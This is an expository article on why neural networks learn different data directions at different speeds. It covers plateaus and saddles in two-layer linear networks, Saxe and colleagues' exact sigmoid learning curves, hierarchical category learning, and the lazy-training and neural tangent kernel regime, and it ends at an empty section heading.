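# Timescale separation in neural network training: how data statistics and initial weights set the order of learning

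## Directions in the data and two laws of growth

Timescale separation in training means that a neural network learns different things at such different speeds that it finishes one before it has properly begun another. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. In many networks the loss stays almost flat for a long stretch, drops quickly, then stays flat again at a lower level, and at each drop the network learns another piece of the task. The order matters in practice because training stops when the computing budget runs out. As Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, anything that has not emerged by then is missing from the final model.

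Correlations in the training data and the size of the initial weights both strongly affect the order of learning. How much each matters depends on how the network's output varies with its weights, and two short equations are enough to show why.

The standard training method is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss L with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a short distance downhill. If θ stands for all the weights and η for the step size (the learning rate), one step replaces θ by θ − η ∂L/∂θ. Theorists usually study the limit of very small steps, where the sequence of steps becomes a smooth path:

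dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ

This is gradient flow. Time t is the learning rate η times the number of steps, so at a fixed learning rate, training twice as long means taking twice as many steps.

### A small network and a small dataset

A two-layer network feeds an input vector x to a row of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the input coordinates, applies a fixed function to it, and passes the result to the outputs through a second set of weights. A unit includes the hidden neuron and its incoming and outgoing weights. If the fixed function leaves the sum unchanged, the network is linear and its output is W_2 W_1 x, where the matrix W_1 holds the incoming weights and W_2 the outgoing ones. Training starts from random weights of typical size ε, the initialisation scale.

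The second layer of a linear network adds no expressive power, because the single matrix W = W_2 W_1 computes the same function. But the network's training curves are far from linear, and they show the same plateaus and sudden drops as those of more realistic networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied linear networks for this reason in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

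With squared error as the loss, the training of a linear network depends on the data only through two tables of averages. The input covariance Σ_xx holds the average product of every pair of input coordinates. Its eigenvectors are the independent patterns in which the inputs vary, and the eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, ... measure how much they vary along each. The input-output correlation matrix Σ_yx holds the average product of every output coordinate with every input coordinate. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

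Σ_yx = s_1 q_1 r_1ᵀ + s_2 q_2 r_2ᵀ + ...

Each r_k is an input pattern and each q_k is an output pattern, all of length one. The input patterns are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output patterns. The singular value s_k measures how strongly r_k predicts q_k, and by convention the singular values are listed from largest to smallest. Each pair of patterns r_k and q_k is called a direction, or mode.

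Suppose there are two inputs, each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations occur equally often. The correct outputs are (3, 3) for (1, 1), (1, −1) for (1, −1), (−1, 1) for (−1, 1), and (−3, −3) for (−1, −1). Each input coordinate has mean square 1 and the two are uncorrelated, so Σ_xx is the identity matrix and both its eigenvalues are 1. Averaging the products of outputs and inputs gives a Σ_yx with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The decomposition separates this matrix into a strong and a weak pattern that are not obvious from its entries. The output is three times the input when the two inputs agree, and equals the input when they differ. So s_1 = 3, with the pattern (1, 1), and s_2 = 1, with the pattern (1, −1), both scaled to length one.

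Directions in a dataset can correspond to familiar distinctions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use a dataset of four items (canary, salmon, oak, rose) and properties such as "can move", "can fly" and "has petals". One direction separates animals from plants, and finer ones separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The animal-plant direction has a larger singular value than the finer ones because it accounts for more of the data.

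### One layer: no waiting

The simplest case has one matrix of weights, straight from input to output. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

dW/dt = Σ_yx − W Σ_xx

In coordinates that line up with the eigenvectors of Σ_xx, this breaks up into separate equations. Write w_k for a weight on eigenvector k and m_k for the value that fits the data best. Then

dw_k/dt = λ_k (m_k − w_k), and therefore m_k − w_k(t) = (m_k − w_k(0)) exp(−λ_k t)

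As Advani and Saxe (2017) stress in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, the error along each eigenvector decays exponentially at a rate that depends only on that eigenvector's eigenvalue. With eigenvalues 4 and 0.04, removing 99% of the error takes a time of 1.15 along one eigenvector and 115 along the other. This is already timescale separation, and the input covariance alone sets the order of learning.

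The loss has no initial plateau, though, because it is a sum of decaying exponentials and so falls fastest at the start. It can still have a long, slow tail. The size of the initial weights hardly matters either. If the target is 1 and λ_k = 1, a weight that starts at 0.01 gets halfway after a time of 0.683, and one that starts at 0.001 after 0.692. The initial weights do matter when an eigenvalue is exactly zero, which is unavoidable when there are fewer training examples than input coordinates. Advani and Saxe call the corresponding directions a frozen subspace. The data don't affect the weights along these directions, so they keep their initial values however long training lasts.

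Real training takes finite steps. The appendix of *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) shows that each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ_k. With ηλ_k = 0.01, a hundred steps leave 36.6% of the error, against 36.8% under gradient flow, so gradient flow is a good approximation when the steps are small. Raising η speeds up the slow directions only to a limit, because once η exceeds 2/λ_1 the error along the top eigenvector grows. With eigenvalues 4 and 0.04, this limits the slow direction to losing at most 2% of its error per step. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla had already computed the learning time of a simple network from the eigenvalues of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which for a linear unit is Σ_xx, in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (1990).

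On the two-input dataset, both eigenvalues of Σ_xx are 1, so a one-layer network learns both directions at the same pace, and from zero weights its loss (half the average squared error) falls as 5 exp(−2t). The singular values 3 and 1 determine where the weights end up and have no influence on how long they take. Add a hidden layer and this changes. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, set the two solutions side by side: the eigenvalue of Σ_xx sets the speed of the one-layer network, and the singular value of Σ_yx sets the speed of the two-layer one. (The comparison assumes that the input patterns r_k are also eigenvectors of Σ_xx, as they are here.)

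### Weights that multiply each other

To see where the singular value comes in, shrink the two-layer linear network to a single path, with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. Its output is abx. If the input has mean square 1 and its correlation with the correct output is s, Saxe and colleagues' equations for one direction are

da/dt = b (s − ab), db/dt = a (s − ab)

The slope for a contains b as a factor, and the other way round. Each weight can only move as fast as its partner's size allows, so when both are tiny, both crawl. While ab is negligible next to s, and with a and b both equal to w, the equations reduce to

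dw/dt = s w (the linear growth law)

Now let the output be a product of three weights, abcx. The slope for each weight then contains the product of the two others, and with all three equal to w the start of training follows

dw/dt = s w² (the quadratic growth law)

Growth in two-layer linear networks initially follows the linear law. In two-layer networks whose units square their weighted sum, it initially follows the quadratic law, because squaring makes the incoming weight appear twice in the product. Both laws hold only while the weights are near zero. Once the product of weights becomes comparable to s, the omitted factor slows the growth to a stop.

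Under the linear law, w(t) = w_0 exp(st), so a weight takes time ln(1/w_0)/s to grow from w_0 to 1. Under the quadratic law, 1/w(t) = 1/w_0 − st, so the same growth takes (1/w_0 − 1)/s. Random initialisation often produces differences as small as that between 0.010 and 0.008. With s = 1, weights starting at these values reach 1 at times of about 4.6 and 4.8 under the linear law, and 99 and 124 under the quadratic law.

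| | dw/dt = s w | dw/dt = s w² |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the 0.010 weight to reach 1 | 4.6 | 99 |
| Size of the 0.008 weight at that moment | 0.80 | 0.038 |
| Time for the 0.008 weight to reach 1 | 4.8 | 124 |
| Time to reach 1 from 0.0001 | 9.2 | 9,999 |

Under the linear law, the ratio between the two weights never changes. The smaller one starts at 80% of the larger and is still at 80% when the larger reaches 1. Under the quadratic law, the larger weight grows faster even relative to its size, so it pulls further ahead and reaches 1 while the other is still at about 0.04. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, call this a rich-get-richer process.

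Under the linear law, weights separate because of differences in s. In the two-input dataset the rates are 3 and 1. If both directions start with weights of 0.01, the strong direction reaches 1 after a time of about 1.5, when the weak one has only reached 0.046. Smaller initial weights widen the gap because the two exponentials have longer to diverge. If both directions start at one millionth, the weak one is still at 0.0001 when the strong one reaches 1. The initialisation scale therefore affects how sharply all the directions separate, but small random differences between individual weights do not matter.

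The linear law separates weights by rate, and the quadratic law also separates them by starting size. Under the quadratic law, a weight that starts larger can therefore reach 1 before a weight with a higher rate. If the weight that starts at 0.008 has a rate of 1.2 and the weight that starts at 0.010 has a rate of 1, the faster one reaches 1 first under the linear law, at time 4.0 against 4.6. Under the quadratic law it reaches 1 second, at time 103 against 99.

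### Saddles, plateaus and escape times

Under either law, a weight at exactly zero stays there. The origin is a saddle, meaning that the gradient is zero there but the loss still decreases in some direction. For the single path with weights a and b, the loss is ½(s − ab)², up to a constant. Raising both weights slightly from zero lowers this loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it.

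The saddle at the origin is flatter when three weights multiply than when two do. Near the origin, the loss drops by roughly s w² with two weights and s w³ with three. At s = 1 and w = 0.01, those drops are 0.0001 and 0.000001. With three weights, the loss surface has no downward curvature at the origin, which makes it a degenerate saddle. Rawal and DeWeese note that analyses based on curvature can miss the resulting delay altogether.

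A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls, usually because the weights are close to a saddle. If s = 1 and the weights start at 0.01, then under the linear law w reaches 0.1 halfway through the time it takes to reach 1, and the loss has by then dropped by 2%. Under the quadratic law, w reaches 0.1 after 90 of the 99 units of time, when the loss has dropped by only 0.2%, so almost all of the drop happens in roughly the last tenth of the time. The loss curve therefore stays flat for a long time and then falls abruptly, even though the data and the learning rate don't change.

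The escape time is how long the weights stay near the saddle before some of them grow to ordinary size. Defining "ordinary size" requires a threshold, but the exact choice matters little when the initial weights are small. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.1 shortens the escape by 2.3/s under the linear law and by 9/s under the quadratic law, whatever the starting size, while the escape time itself grows without limit as the initial weights shrink. Rawal and DeWeese fix a small threshold and count the number r of small weights that multiply each other. Near zero, growth is then proportional to w to the power r − 1. The one-layer network is the case r = 1, where the weights grow at a constant rate from the start and so have no initial delay, however small they are.

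A network with several directions can pass near more than one saddle during training. On the two-input dataset, the loss of a two-layer linear network with small initial weights starts at 5. Once the network has learned the strong direction, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is again nearly zero, because the strong direction's error is almost gone and the weak direction's weights are still tiny. The weak direction then takes about 3.1 more units of time to grow from 0.046 to 1, so the second plateau lasts about twice as long as the first.

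## Exact learning curves of two-layer linear networks, 1989 to 2019

On the two-input dataset, training passes close to two saddles. One is the origin, and the other is the point where the network has learned only the strong direction. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, found all the stationary points of two-layer linear networks, meaning the weights at which the gradient is zero. They showed that every stationary point is a saddle except the best fit the network can reach.

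Their network has n inputs, n outputs and p hidden units, with p no larger than n, and the loss is squared error. The hidden layer limits the overall map W_2 W_1 to rank p. Without that limit, the best linear map would be the ordinary regression solution, Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹. At every stationary point, the network computes this regression map projected onto some of the eigenvectors of the covariance of the regression's predictions. If the inputs are white, meaning that Σ_xx is the identity matrix, those eigenvectors are the output patterns q_k and the eigenvalues are s_k². At each stationary point, the network has then learned some of these patterns at full strength and the others not at all.

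The loss at a stationary point is half the sum of s_k² over the directions the network has not learned. For the two-input dataset (s_1 = 3, s_2 = 1) and two hidden units, there are four possible combinations of learned directions. The loss is 5 with neither direction learned, 4.5 with only the weak one, 0.5 with only the strong one, and 0 with both. With 32 directions and 32 hidden units, there are more than four billion combinations.

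A network with a single hidden unit that has learned only the weak direction shows why the wrong lists are saddles. Mixing a fraction δ of the strong direction's output pattern into the unit's own, then refitting the incoming weights, lowers the loss by ½ (s_1² − s_2²) δ²/(1 + δ²), which is about 0.04 for δ = 0.1. The loss falls however small δ is, so the point is not a minimum. The same argument applies whenever the list leaves out a direction stronger than one it includes. A network with an idle hidden unit can always lower the loss by using it, so only the list of the p strongest directions is a minimum.

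Gradient descent on such a network therefore can't get trapped in a poor local minimum, though it can take a long time. Baldi noted in a short follow-up, *Linear Learning*, that saddles with lower loss are harder to leave because fewer directions lead down from them. He also speculated that the number and spacing of the saddles met early in training could guide the choice of learning rate. Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) extended the result about local minima to linear networks of any depth and showed that degenerate saddles appear in networks with three or more weight matrices. Knowing where the saddles are is not enough to predict which ones a training run will visit or how long it will stay near each.

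### Cooperation and competition

Saxe and colleagues supplied the timing in 2013. They began with gradient flow for both weight matrices:

τ dW_1/dt = W_2ᵀ (Σ_yx − W_2 W_1 Σ_xx)

τ dW_2/dt = (Σ_yx − W_2 W_1 Σ_xx) W_1ᵀ

The bracket is the part of the input-output correlation that the network does not yet reproduce, and each layer changes in proportion to the bracket times the other layer. The constant τ, which is inversely proportional to the learning rate, appears because time is measured in passes through the training data. Setting τ = 1 gives the time unit of the earlier examples.

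These equations multiply up to three unknown weights together, and nobody has solved them for an arbitrary starting point and arbitrary data. The 2013 paper makes them tractable through a series of simplifications, first assuming white inputs, meaning that every coordinate has variance one and no two correlate. Engineers often whiten data anyway, by rotating and rescaling the inputs. Σ_xx then drops out of the equations, so learning depends on the data only through Σ_yx.

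A change of coordinates gives two vectors for each direction k, each with one entry per hidden unit. The entries of a_k = W_1 r_k measure how strongly the input pattern r_k drives each hidden unit, and those of b_k = W_2ᵀ q_k measure how strongly each hidden unit drives the output pattern q_k. This change is a rotation, so it loses no information. The dot product a_k·b_k is the strength u_k with which the network turns r_k into q_k, and it should end at s_k. The dot products a_j·b_k for different directions j and k measure crosstalk and should end at zero. On the two-input dataset, crosstalk from the first direction to the second would make the network respond to two equal inputs with two unequal outputs.

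In these coordinates the equation for a_k is

τ da_k/dt = (s_k − a_k·b_k) b_k − Σ_{j≠k} (a_k·b_j) b_j

and the equation for b_k is the same with the letters a and b exchanged. The first term is cooperation. While the strength is below s_k, a_k moves towards b_k and b_k towards a_k, so both vectors grow and turn to point the same way. The sum is competition: wherever a_k overlaps with the b_j of another direction, the sum pushes a_k away from it. Over time this drives different directions to occupy perpendicular vectors in the space of hidden units. A space of p hidden units has room for only p of those, which is Baldi and Hornik's rank limit in another form.

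### The aligned start

Competition between directions makes the equations hard to solve, and Saxe and colleagues removed it by choosing the initial weights. They assigned each direction k its own unit vector in the space of hidden units, with all these vectors perpendicular to one another, and started both a_k and b_k along that vector. In the simplest case, hidden unit k carries only direction k. All crosstalk is then zero at the start, and the equations keep it at zero, so each direction evolves as if it were alone in the network. The lengths a and b of its two vectors follow the single-path equations throughout training, τ da/dt = b (s − ab) and τ db/dt = a (s − ab).

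This initialization requires first computing the singular vectors of the data, so it isn't practical. Its relevance to ordinary training depends on whether small random weights end up close to it. The 2013 simulations suggested that they do, and work from 2021 onwards explains how.

Doubling a and halving b leaves the product ab, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Saxe and colleagues use Noether's theorem, from physics, to link this symmetry to a conserved quantity, a² − b². It stays constant because a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ. If a starts at 0.01 and b at 0.008, the difference between their squares stays at 0.000036, and by the time the product reaches 1, the weights differ by only 0.000018. Small initial weights therefore lead the two layers to contribute almost equally to the product.

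### The sigmoid and its timing

Now follow the strength u = ab. By the product rule, its rate of change is (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ. When a and b are equal, a² + b² is just 2u, and

τ du/dt = 2u (s − u)

Biologists know this equation as logistic growth, where a population grows in proportion to its size until it nears a ceiling. Its solution is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u_0)

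Turning this round gives the time to grow from u_0 to any later value u_f:

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u_f (s − u_0) / (u_0 (s − u_f)) ]

Saxe and colleagues set the starting strength to a small number ε and call learning finished when u is within ε of s. The time is then (τ/s) ln(s/ε), inversely proportional to the singular value apart from a slowly varying logarithm. (Their ε is a strength. If ε is instead the typical size of a single weight, u_0 is of order ε².) The time to get exactly halfway is (τ/2s) ln(s/u_0 − 1). With τ = 1:

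| Singular value s | Half-time, two layers, u_0 = 10⁻⁶ | Half-time, two layers, u_0 = 10⁻¹² | Time from 10% to 90% of s, two layers | Half-time, one layer from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.90 | 3.63 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 7.08 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 13.82 | 2.20 | 0.69 |

Singular values that differ only by factors of two can produce timescale separation. When the strongest of the three directions is halfway to its final strength, at time 1.90, the second has reached a strength of 0.002 and the third 0.00004.

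The initial strength u_0 affects how long the wait lasts but not how long the rise takes. Squaring u_0, for example from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², roughly doubles the half-time, while the rise from 10% to 90% always takes 2.2 τ/s. As u_0 approaches zero, the rise takes up a vanishing fraction of the total time, so training can look arbitrarily stage-like.

Small initial weights produce visible plateaus in the loss only if there are also gaps between the singular values of the data. With u_0 = 10⁻⁶ and singular values 1 and 0.9, for example, the half-times are 6.91 and 7.62. Each climb takes more than two units of time, so the two curves overlap heavily and the loss shows a single drop.

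The assumption that a equals b is mild. With c as the conserved difference a² − b², the equation becomes τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u), which reduces to the earlier one when c is small compared with u. When s = 1, a pair of weights that starts at 0.01 and 0 takes 5.3 units of time to get halfway, compared with 4.6 for a pair that starts at 0.01 and 0.01. Saxe and colleagues also conclude in an appendix that the learning time remains of order τ/s as long as the imbalance is small.

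### A test on data from a tree

The sigmoid is exact for the aligned start, but real training starts from random weights. To test the sigmoid in that case, Saxe and colleagues generated a hierarchical dataset. It had 32 perpendicular input patterns, one for each item, and each item's correct output was a vector of 1,000 features. To make each feature, they drew 1 or −1 at the top of a binary tree and passed it down the branches, with a 10% chance of a sign flip on every branch. Five rounds of splitting produced 32 leaves, one for each item. Items with a recent common ancestor agree on most features, and more distantly related items agree on fewer.

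They trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, at an initial strength of about 10⁻⁶, and a second network whose hidden units apply tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1. For the tanh network, they computed the correlation between its inputs and outputs during training and measured how strongly each of the data's directions appeared in it. They then compared seven directions with the sigmoid formula, which reasonably approximated the curves of both networks.

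Over 100 random starts, the networks reached the halfway point later than the formula gives, because the directions compete when they don't start aligned and the squashing in the tanh units also slows learning. Tanh is almost linear for small sums, so the formula should work early in training, but Saxe and colleagues warned that its good agreement later on probably depended on the task.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

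The paper on semantic development, which appeared in a journal in 2019, explains why tree data have the singular values that they do. Saxe and colleagues worked out the singular value decomposition for this kind of tree in the limit of many features. Every direction corresponds to a split at one level of the tree, and its singular value depends only on the level. Applying their result to the 32-item tree gives:

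| What the directions distinguish | Number of directions | Singular value, relative to the largest | Learning time τ/s, relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (what all items share) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| The two halves of the tree | 1 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Quarters within a half | 2 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| Eighths within a quarter | 4 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Pairs within an eighth | 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| The two items of a pair | 16 | 0.23 | 4.3 |

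With only 1,000 random features, the actual values scatter around these. Broader splits have larger singular values because the square of a singular value is proportional to an item's total similarity to its own group minus its total similarity to the neighbouring group, and a broad split adds up this difference over many items. In the 32-item tree, the total is 3.13 for the split into halves and 0.36 for the split between two items of a pair.

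A two-layer network learns the broad distinctions first. Developmental psychologists report the same order in children, who separate animals from plants before they separate birds from fish, and earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had shown it too. The small dataset of canary, salmon, oak and rose has seven properties. All four items share one, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own. If the entries of Σ_yx are ones and zeros, the singular values are 2.65 for what all four items share, 1.73 for animal against plant, and 1 each for bird against fish and tree against flower. Starting from u_0 = 10⁻⁴, the half-times for these three values are 1.9, 2.8 and 4.6.

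Staged learning can temporarily make an individual output less accurate. For example, the network's output for "can fly" should be 0 when the input is the salmon. The shared direction contributes 0.25 to this output because one of the four items flies, and the animal-plant direction adds another 0.25 because one of the two animals flies. The bird-fish direction then subtracts 0.5. Between the second and third stages, the output is therefore close to 0.5, although no training example showed a flying salmon. The total error over all items and properties never increases, even while the error on this output grows. Saxe and colleagues compare this temporary mistake with children insisting that worms have bones. A one-layer network trained on the same data never makes this kind of mistake, because every output moves steadily from its starting value to its correct one.

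The comparison with children is qualitative, and Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model captures very little of semantic cognition. The singular values set the order of learning, and a category's breadth matters only through them. If neighbouring groups at some level are negatively similar (they tend to have opposite features), the singular value at that level increases and those at the levels above decrease. The network can then learn an intermediate category first. Saxe and colleagues offer this as an account of why people often learn names such as "bird" before "animal" or "robin".

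A category also doesn't have to be large. Suppose that K_o items share K_f features with probability p, in a dataset of N_o items and N_f features where any other feature turns up with probability q. The network can pick out the category when

[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

exceeds 1. Below that threshold the category disappears into the noise. When the first factor is 1, 40 items that share 40 features are enough in a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, because the whole expression comes to 1.26.

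### Inputs that vary unequally

Real inputs are rarely white, so Σ_xx has to come back into the equations. The directions still evolve separately if each input pattern r_k is also an eigenvector of Σ_xx. In words, the patterns that predict the output must coincide with the patterns along which the inputs vary independently, although the amounts of variation can differ. Saxe and colleagues derived this condition in an appendix in 2013. From an aligned, balanced start it leads to

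τ du_k/dt = 2u_k (s_k − λ_k u_k)

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, write out the solution:

u_k(t) = (s_k/λ_k) / [1 − (1 − s_k/(λ_k u_0)) e^(−2 s_k t/τ)]

The exponent contains s_k but not λ_k, so the singular value of Σ_yx sets the speed of learning. The input eigenvalue λ_k changes the final strength, s_k/λ_k, but affects the timing only through a logarithm. With s = 2 and u_0 = 10⁻⁶, raising λ from 1 to 4 cuts the final strength from 2 to 0.5 but moves the half-time only from 3.63 to 3.28.

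In Jarvis and colleagues' dataset, a pattern's learning speed does not determine its final strength. Each of the eight examples has three binary input features plus an input that is switched on for that example alone. The outputs repeat some of the binary features and include one unique marker per example. In the simplest version, the features that the output repeats have singular value 1.125 and final strength 1. The binary features that it doesn't repeat have singular value 0.375 and final strength 0.33. The remaining patterns, which identify individual examples, are learned slowest, with singular value 0.125, but they also end at strength 1.

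Input variance also affects learning speed, because the singular value is a product, s_k = λ_k m_k, where λ_k is the input variance along direction k and m_k is the regression coefficient that the network has to reach. A one-layer network learns direction k at the rate λ_k, and a two-layer network at a rate proportional to λ_k m_k, so the two can learn in opposite orders. Suppose one direction has λ = 4 and m = 0.1, and another has λ = 1 and m = 1. Starting from zero, a one-layer network gets halfway along the first at time 0.17 and along the second at 0.69. A two-layer network with u_0 = 10⁻⁶ takes 14.4 for the first and 6.9 for the second. When a network learns to reproduce its own input, Σ_yx equals Σ_xx and every coefficient is 1, so both kinds of network learn in order of input variance.

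Unequal variances also matter when there are too few hidden units to learn every direction, because the directions kept at Baldi and Hornik's global minimum need not be the ones learned fastest. Learning direction k lowers the loss by s_k²/(2λ_k), and the global minimum keeps the directions for which this is largest. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and two directions to learn, the first with s = 2 and λ = 8 and the second with s = 1 and λ = 1. The first grows twice as fast, but learning it lowers the loss by only 0.25, against 0.5 for the second. A network starting from small, equal strengths will learn the first direction, settle near a saddle, and later have to replace it with the second.

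The alignment condition is easy to test by computing the input patterns r_k from Σ_yx and checking whether Σ_xx is close to diagonal in those coordinates. Saxe and colleagues found that it approximately is for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Rubruck and colleagues give a version of the condition in terms of examples. The closed-form curves apply if the matrix of similarities between all pairs of inputs commutes with the corresponding matrix for outputs, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

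Rubruck and colleagues needed this because they added a bias term, an extra input that always equals 1, which means the inputs are no longer white. Their hierarchical data still meet the condition. The bias raises the singular value of the direction that links the average input to the average output and leaves the others unchanged. The network then first gives every input the same answer, the average of all correct outputs, and only later learns to tell inputs apart. They found the same early phase in convolutional networks and in people who practised the task over three days.

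### When the directions do not line up

If r_k is not an eigenvector of Σ_xx, the input patterns overlap in the data, and an error in one direction affects learning in the others even when the initial weights are aligned. No general closed-form solution exists. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) analyzed a simple case in detail in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization*. Their network has one output, and the correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs with unit weight vector β. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is 1 + ρ. The overlap A between the spike and β ranges from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel).

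With a single output, Σ_yx has only one singular value and one input pattern, which is Σ_xx β scaled to unit length. This pattern tilts towards the spike because inputs vary so much in that direction. In their main simulation, with ρ = 20 and A = 0.3, the pattern is about 9 degrees from the spike and 64 degrees from β.

Training then goes through two phases. In the first, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops sharply as the weights grow along the pattern in Σ_yx, following the familiar sigmoid. The singular value, 6.4, sets the speed of this growth, and the pattern's strength levels off at the singular value divided by the input variance along the pattern, about 0.31. This phase removes roughly 70% of the loss, even though the weights still point well away from β. In the second phase, the weights turn towards β by growing along a perpendicular pattern whose strength was negligible until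 then. Watanabe and colleagues show that the time this takes is governed by the inverse of the input variance along the new pattern, and that variance is only 1.4.

In the second phase, the loss declines smoothly without another plateau, much as it does in a one-layer network. The outgoing weights are already large, so the new component doesn't have to grow exponentially from almost nothing. Σ_yx controls the first phase of training and Σ_xx the second. The second phase disappears when ρ = 0, A = 0 or A = 1, which are exactly the cases where the pattern in Σ_yx is an eigenvector of Σ_xx. A stronger or better-aligned spike makes the first phase faster and increases its share of the loss. When the spike is weak and poorly aligned, there is no clear boundary between the phases.

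The analysis assumes two layers, small initial weights and a single spike. Natural data usually have many large eigenvalues that fall off gradually, and Watanabe and colleagues leave that case open.

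## Large initial weights and learning with a fixed kernel, from 2018

The plateaus in a two-layer network occur because the weights start near zero and each weight's growth rate is proportional to the other weight. Larger starting weights can remove the plateaus altogether. If the single path with incoming weight a, outgoing weight b and s = 1 starts at a = 10 and b = 0, the outgoing weight grows quickly from the start because its growth rate is proportional to a. The output gets halfway to its target after 0.007 units of time. By the end of training, b has gone from 0 to 0.1, while a has moved only from 10 to 10.0005. Since a is nearly constant, the path behaves like a one-layer network with its input multiplied by 10.

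Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, studied this behaviour in general. Near its starting weights θ_0, any smooth network f(x; θ) is close to its linearisation:

f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

Here ∇f(x; θ_0) lists the slope of the output at x with respect to each weight. The linearisation can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights. Every network follows its linearisation for the first few steps. Training is lazy if the network stays close to its linearisation until training stops.

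To find out when this happens, Chizat and colleagues compared two changes over a single small step: the relative drop in the loss and the relative change in the slopes. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the slopes have changed much. For squared error, that is guaranteed when the following ratio is far below 1:

(distance from the target) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the slopes)²

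For the single path, the ratio is |s − ab|/(a² + b²). It is 0.01 when the weights start at 10 and 0, and about 5,000 when both start at 0.01. If both start at 10, it is about 0.5, because the output starts at 100 and both weights have to shrink to 1. Large weights therefore make training lazy only if the initial output is modest.

Wide networks with random weights meet that condition automatically, because the contributions of their units mostly cancel. In a linear network with p hidden units, the initial strength of a direction is a sum of p random products, so it is of order ε²√p. The sum of squared weights, which sets how fast that strength changes, is about 2pε². With ε = 0.01 and a million hidden units, the strength starts at around 0.1 and the sum of squares is about 200. Weights of 0.01 are therefore large for a network this wide, even though they would be small for a single path.

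A model can train lazily without being wide. Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying the output of almost any smooth model by a large enough constant makes its training lazy, as long as the output starts near zero. Very wide networks are also not always lazy. A two-layer network becomes lazy as its number of units m grows if it divides the sum over those units by √m, but not if it divides by m.

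### One rate for each eigenvector

A few months earlier, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had reached the same limit by letting the width of the hidden layers go to infinity. They followed the network's outputs during training instead of its weights. Suppose there are N training examples with inputs x_i and correct outputs y_i, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Gradient flow moves the weights according to

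dθ/dt = −(1/N) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i)

The output at any input x changes at a rate equal to its slopes times the movement of the weights:

df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σ_i K(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output at x. The equation holds for any network under gradient flow, but it is usually hard to use because K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, K equals a fixed, computable function at initialization and does not change during training.

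If K is constant, the equation splits up just as the one-layer equation did. List the values of K for all pairs of training inputs in an N × N matrix, divide it by N, and call its eigenvalues μ_1, μ_2, ... from largest to smallest. Write the error on the training examples as a sum of the eigenvectors with coefficients c_k. Then

dc_k/dt = −μ_k c_k, and therefore c_k(t) = c_k(0) exp(−μ_k t)

and the loss is

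L(t) = (1/2N) Σ_k c_k(0)² exp(−2 μ_k t)

As with one layer, this sum of decaying exponentials has no plateau, but it has a long tail if the timescales are far apart. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network in this regime visits no saddles. The one-layer network is a special case with K(x, x′) = x · x′, for which the nonzero μ_k are the eigenvalues λ_k of Σ_xx.

The time needed to fully fit the training data depends on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes. The theory is attractive because it replaces an irregular loss surface with a convex problem, which has no poor local minima. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) counts the theory among the most successful tools for analysing how networks train and generalise.

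Jacot and colleagues tested the rates on 512 MNIST digits, using a network with 10,000 units per hidden layer to approximate the limiting kernel. The kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector is almost constant, so it represents an error shared by all the digits. The error halves in a time of 15 along the first eigenvector, 642 along the second and 889 along the third.

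Jacot and colleagues then set a target that differed from the network's initial function only along the second eigenvector, and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. In wider networks, the error followed the predicted exponential more closely and moved less in other directions. The narrower networks seemed to learn faster than the theory predicts. In a separate experiment with inputs on a circle, the kernel grew noticeably during 200 steps at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. They suggest that this growth explains why the narrower networks learned faster.

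### Inputs and architecture set the order

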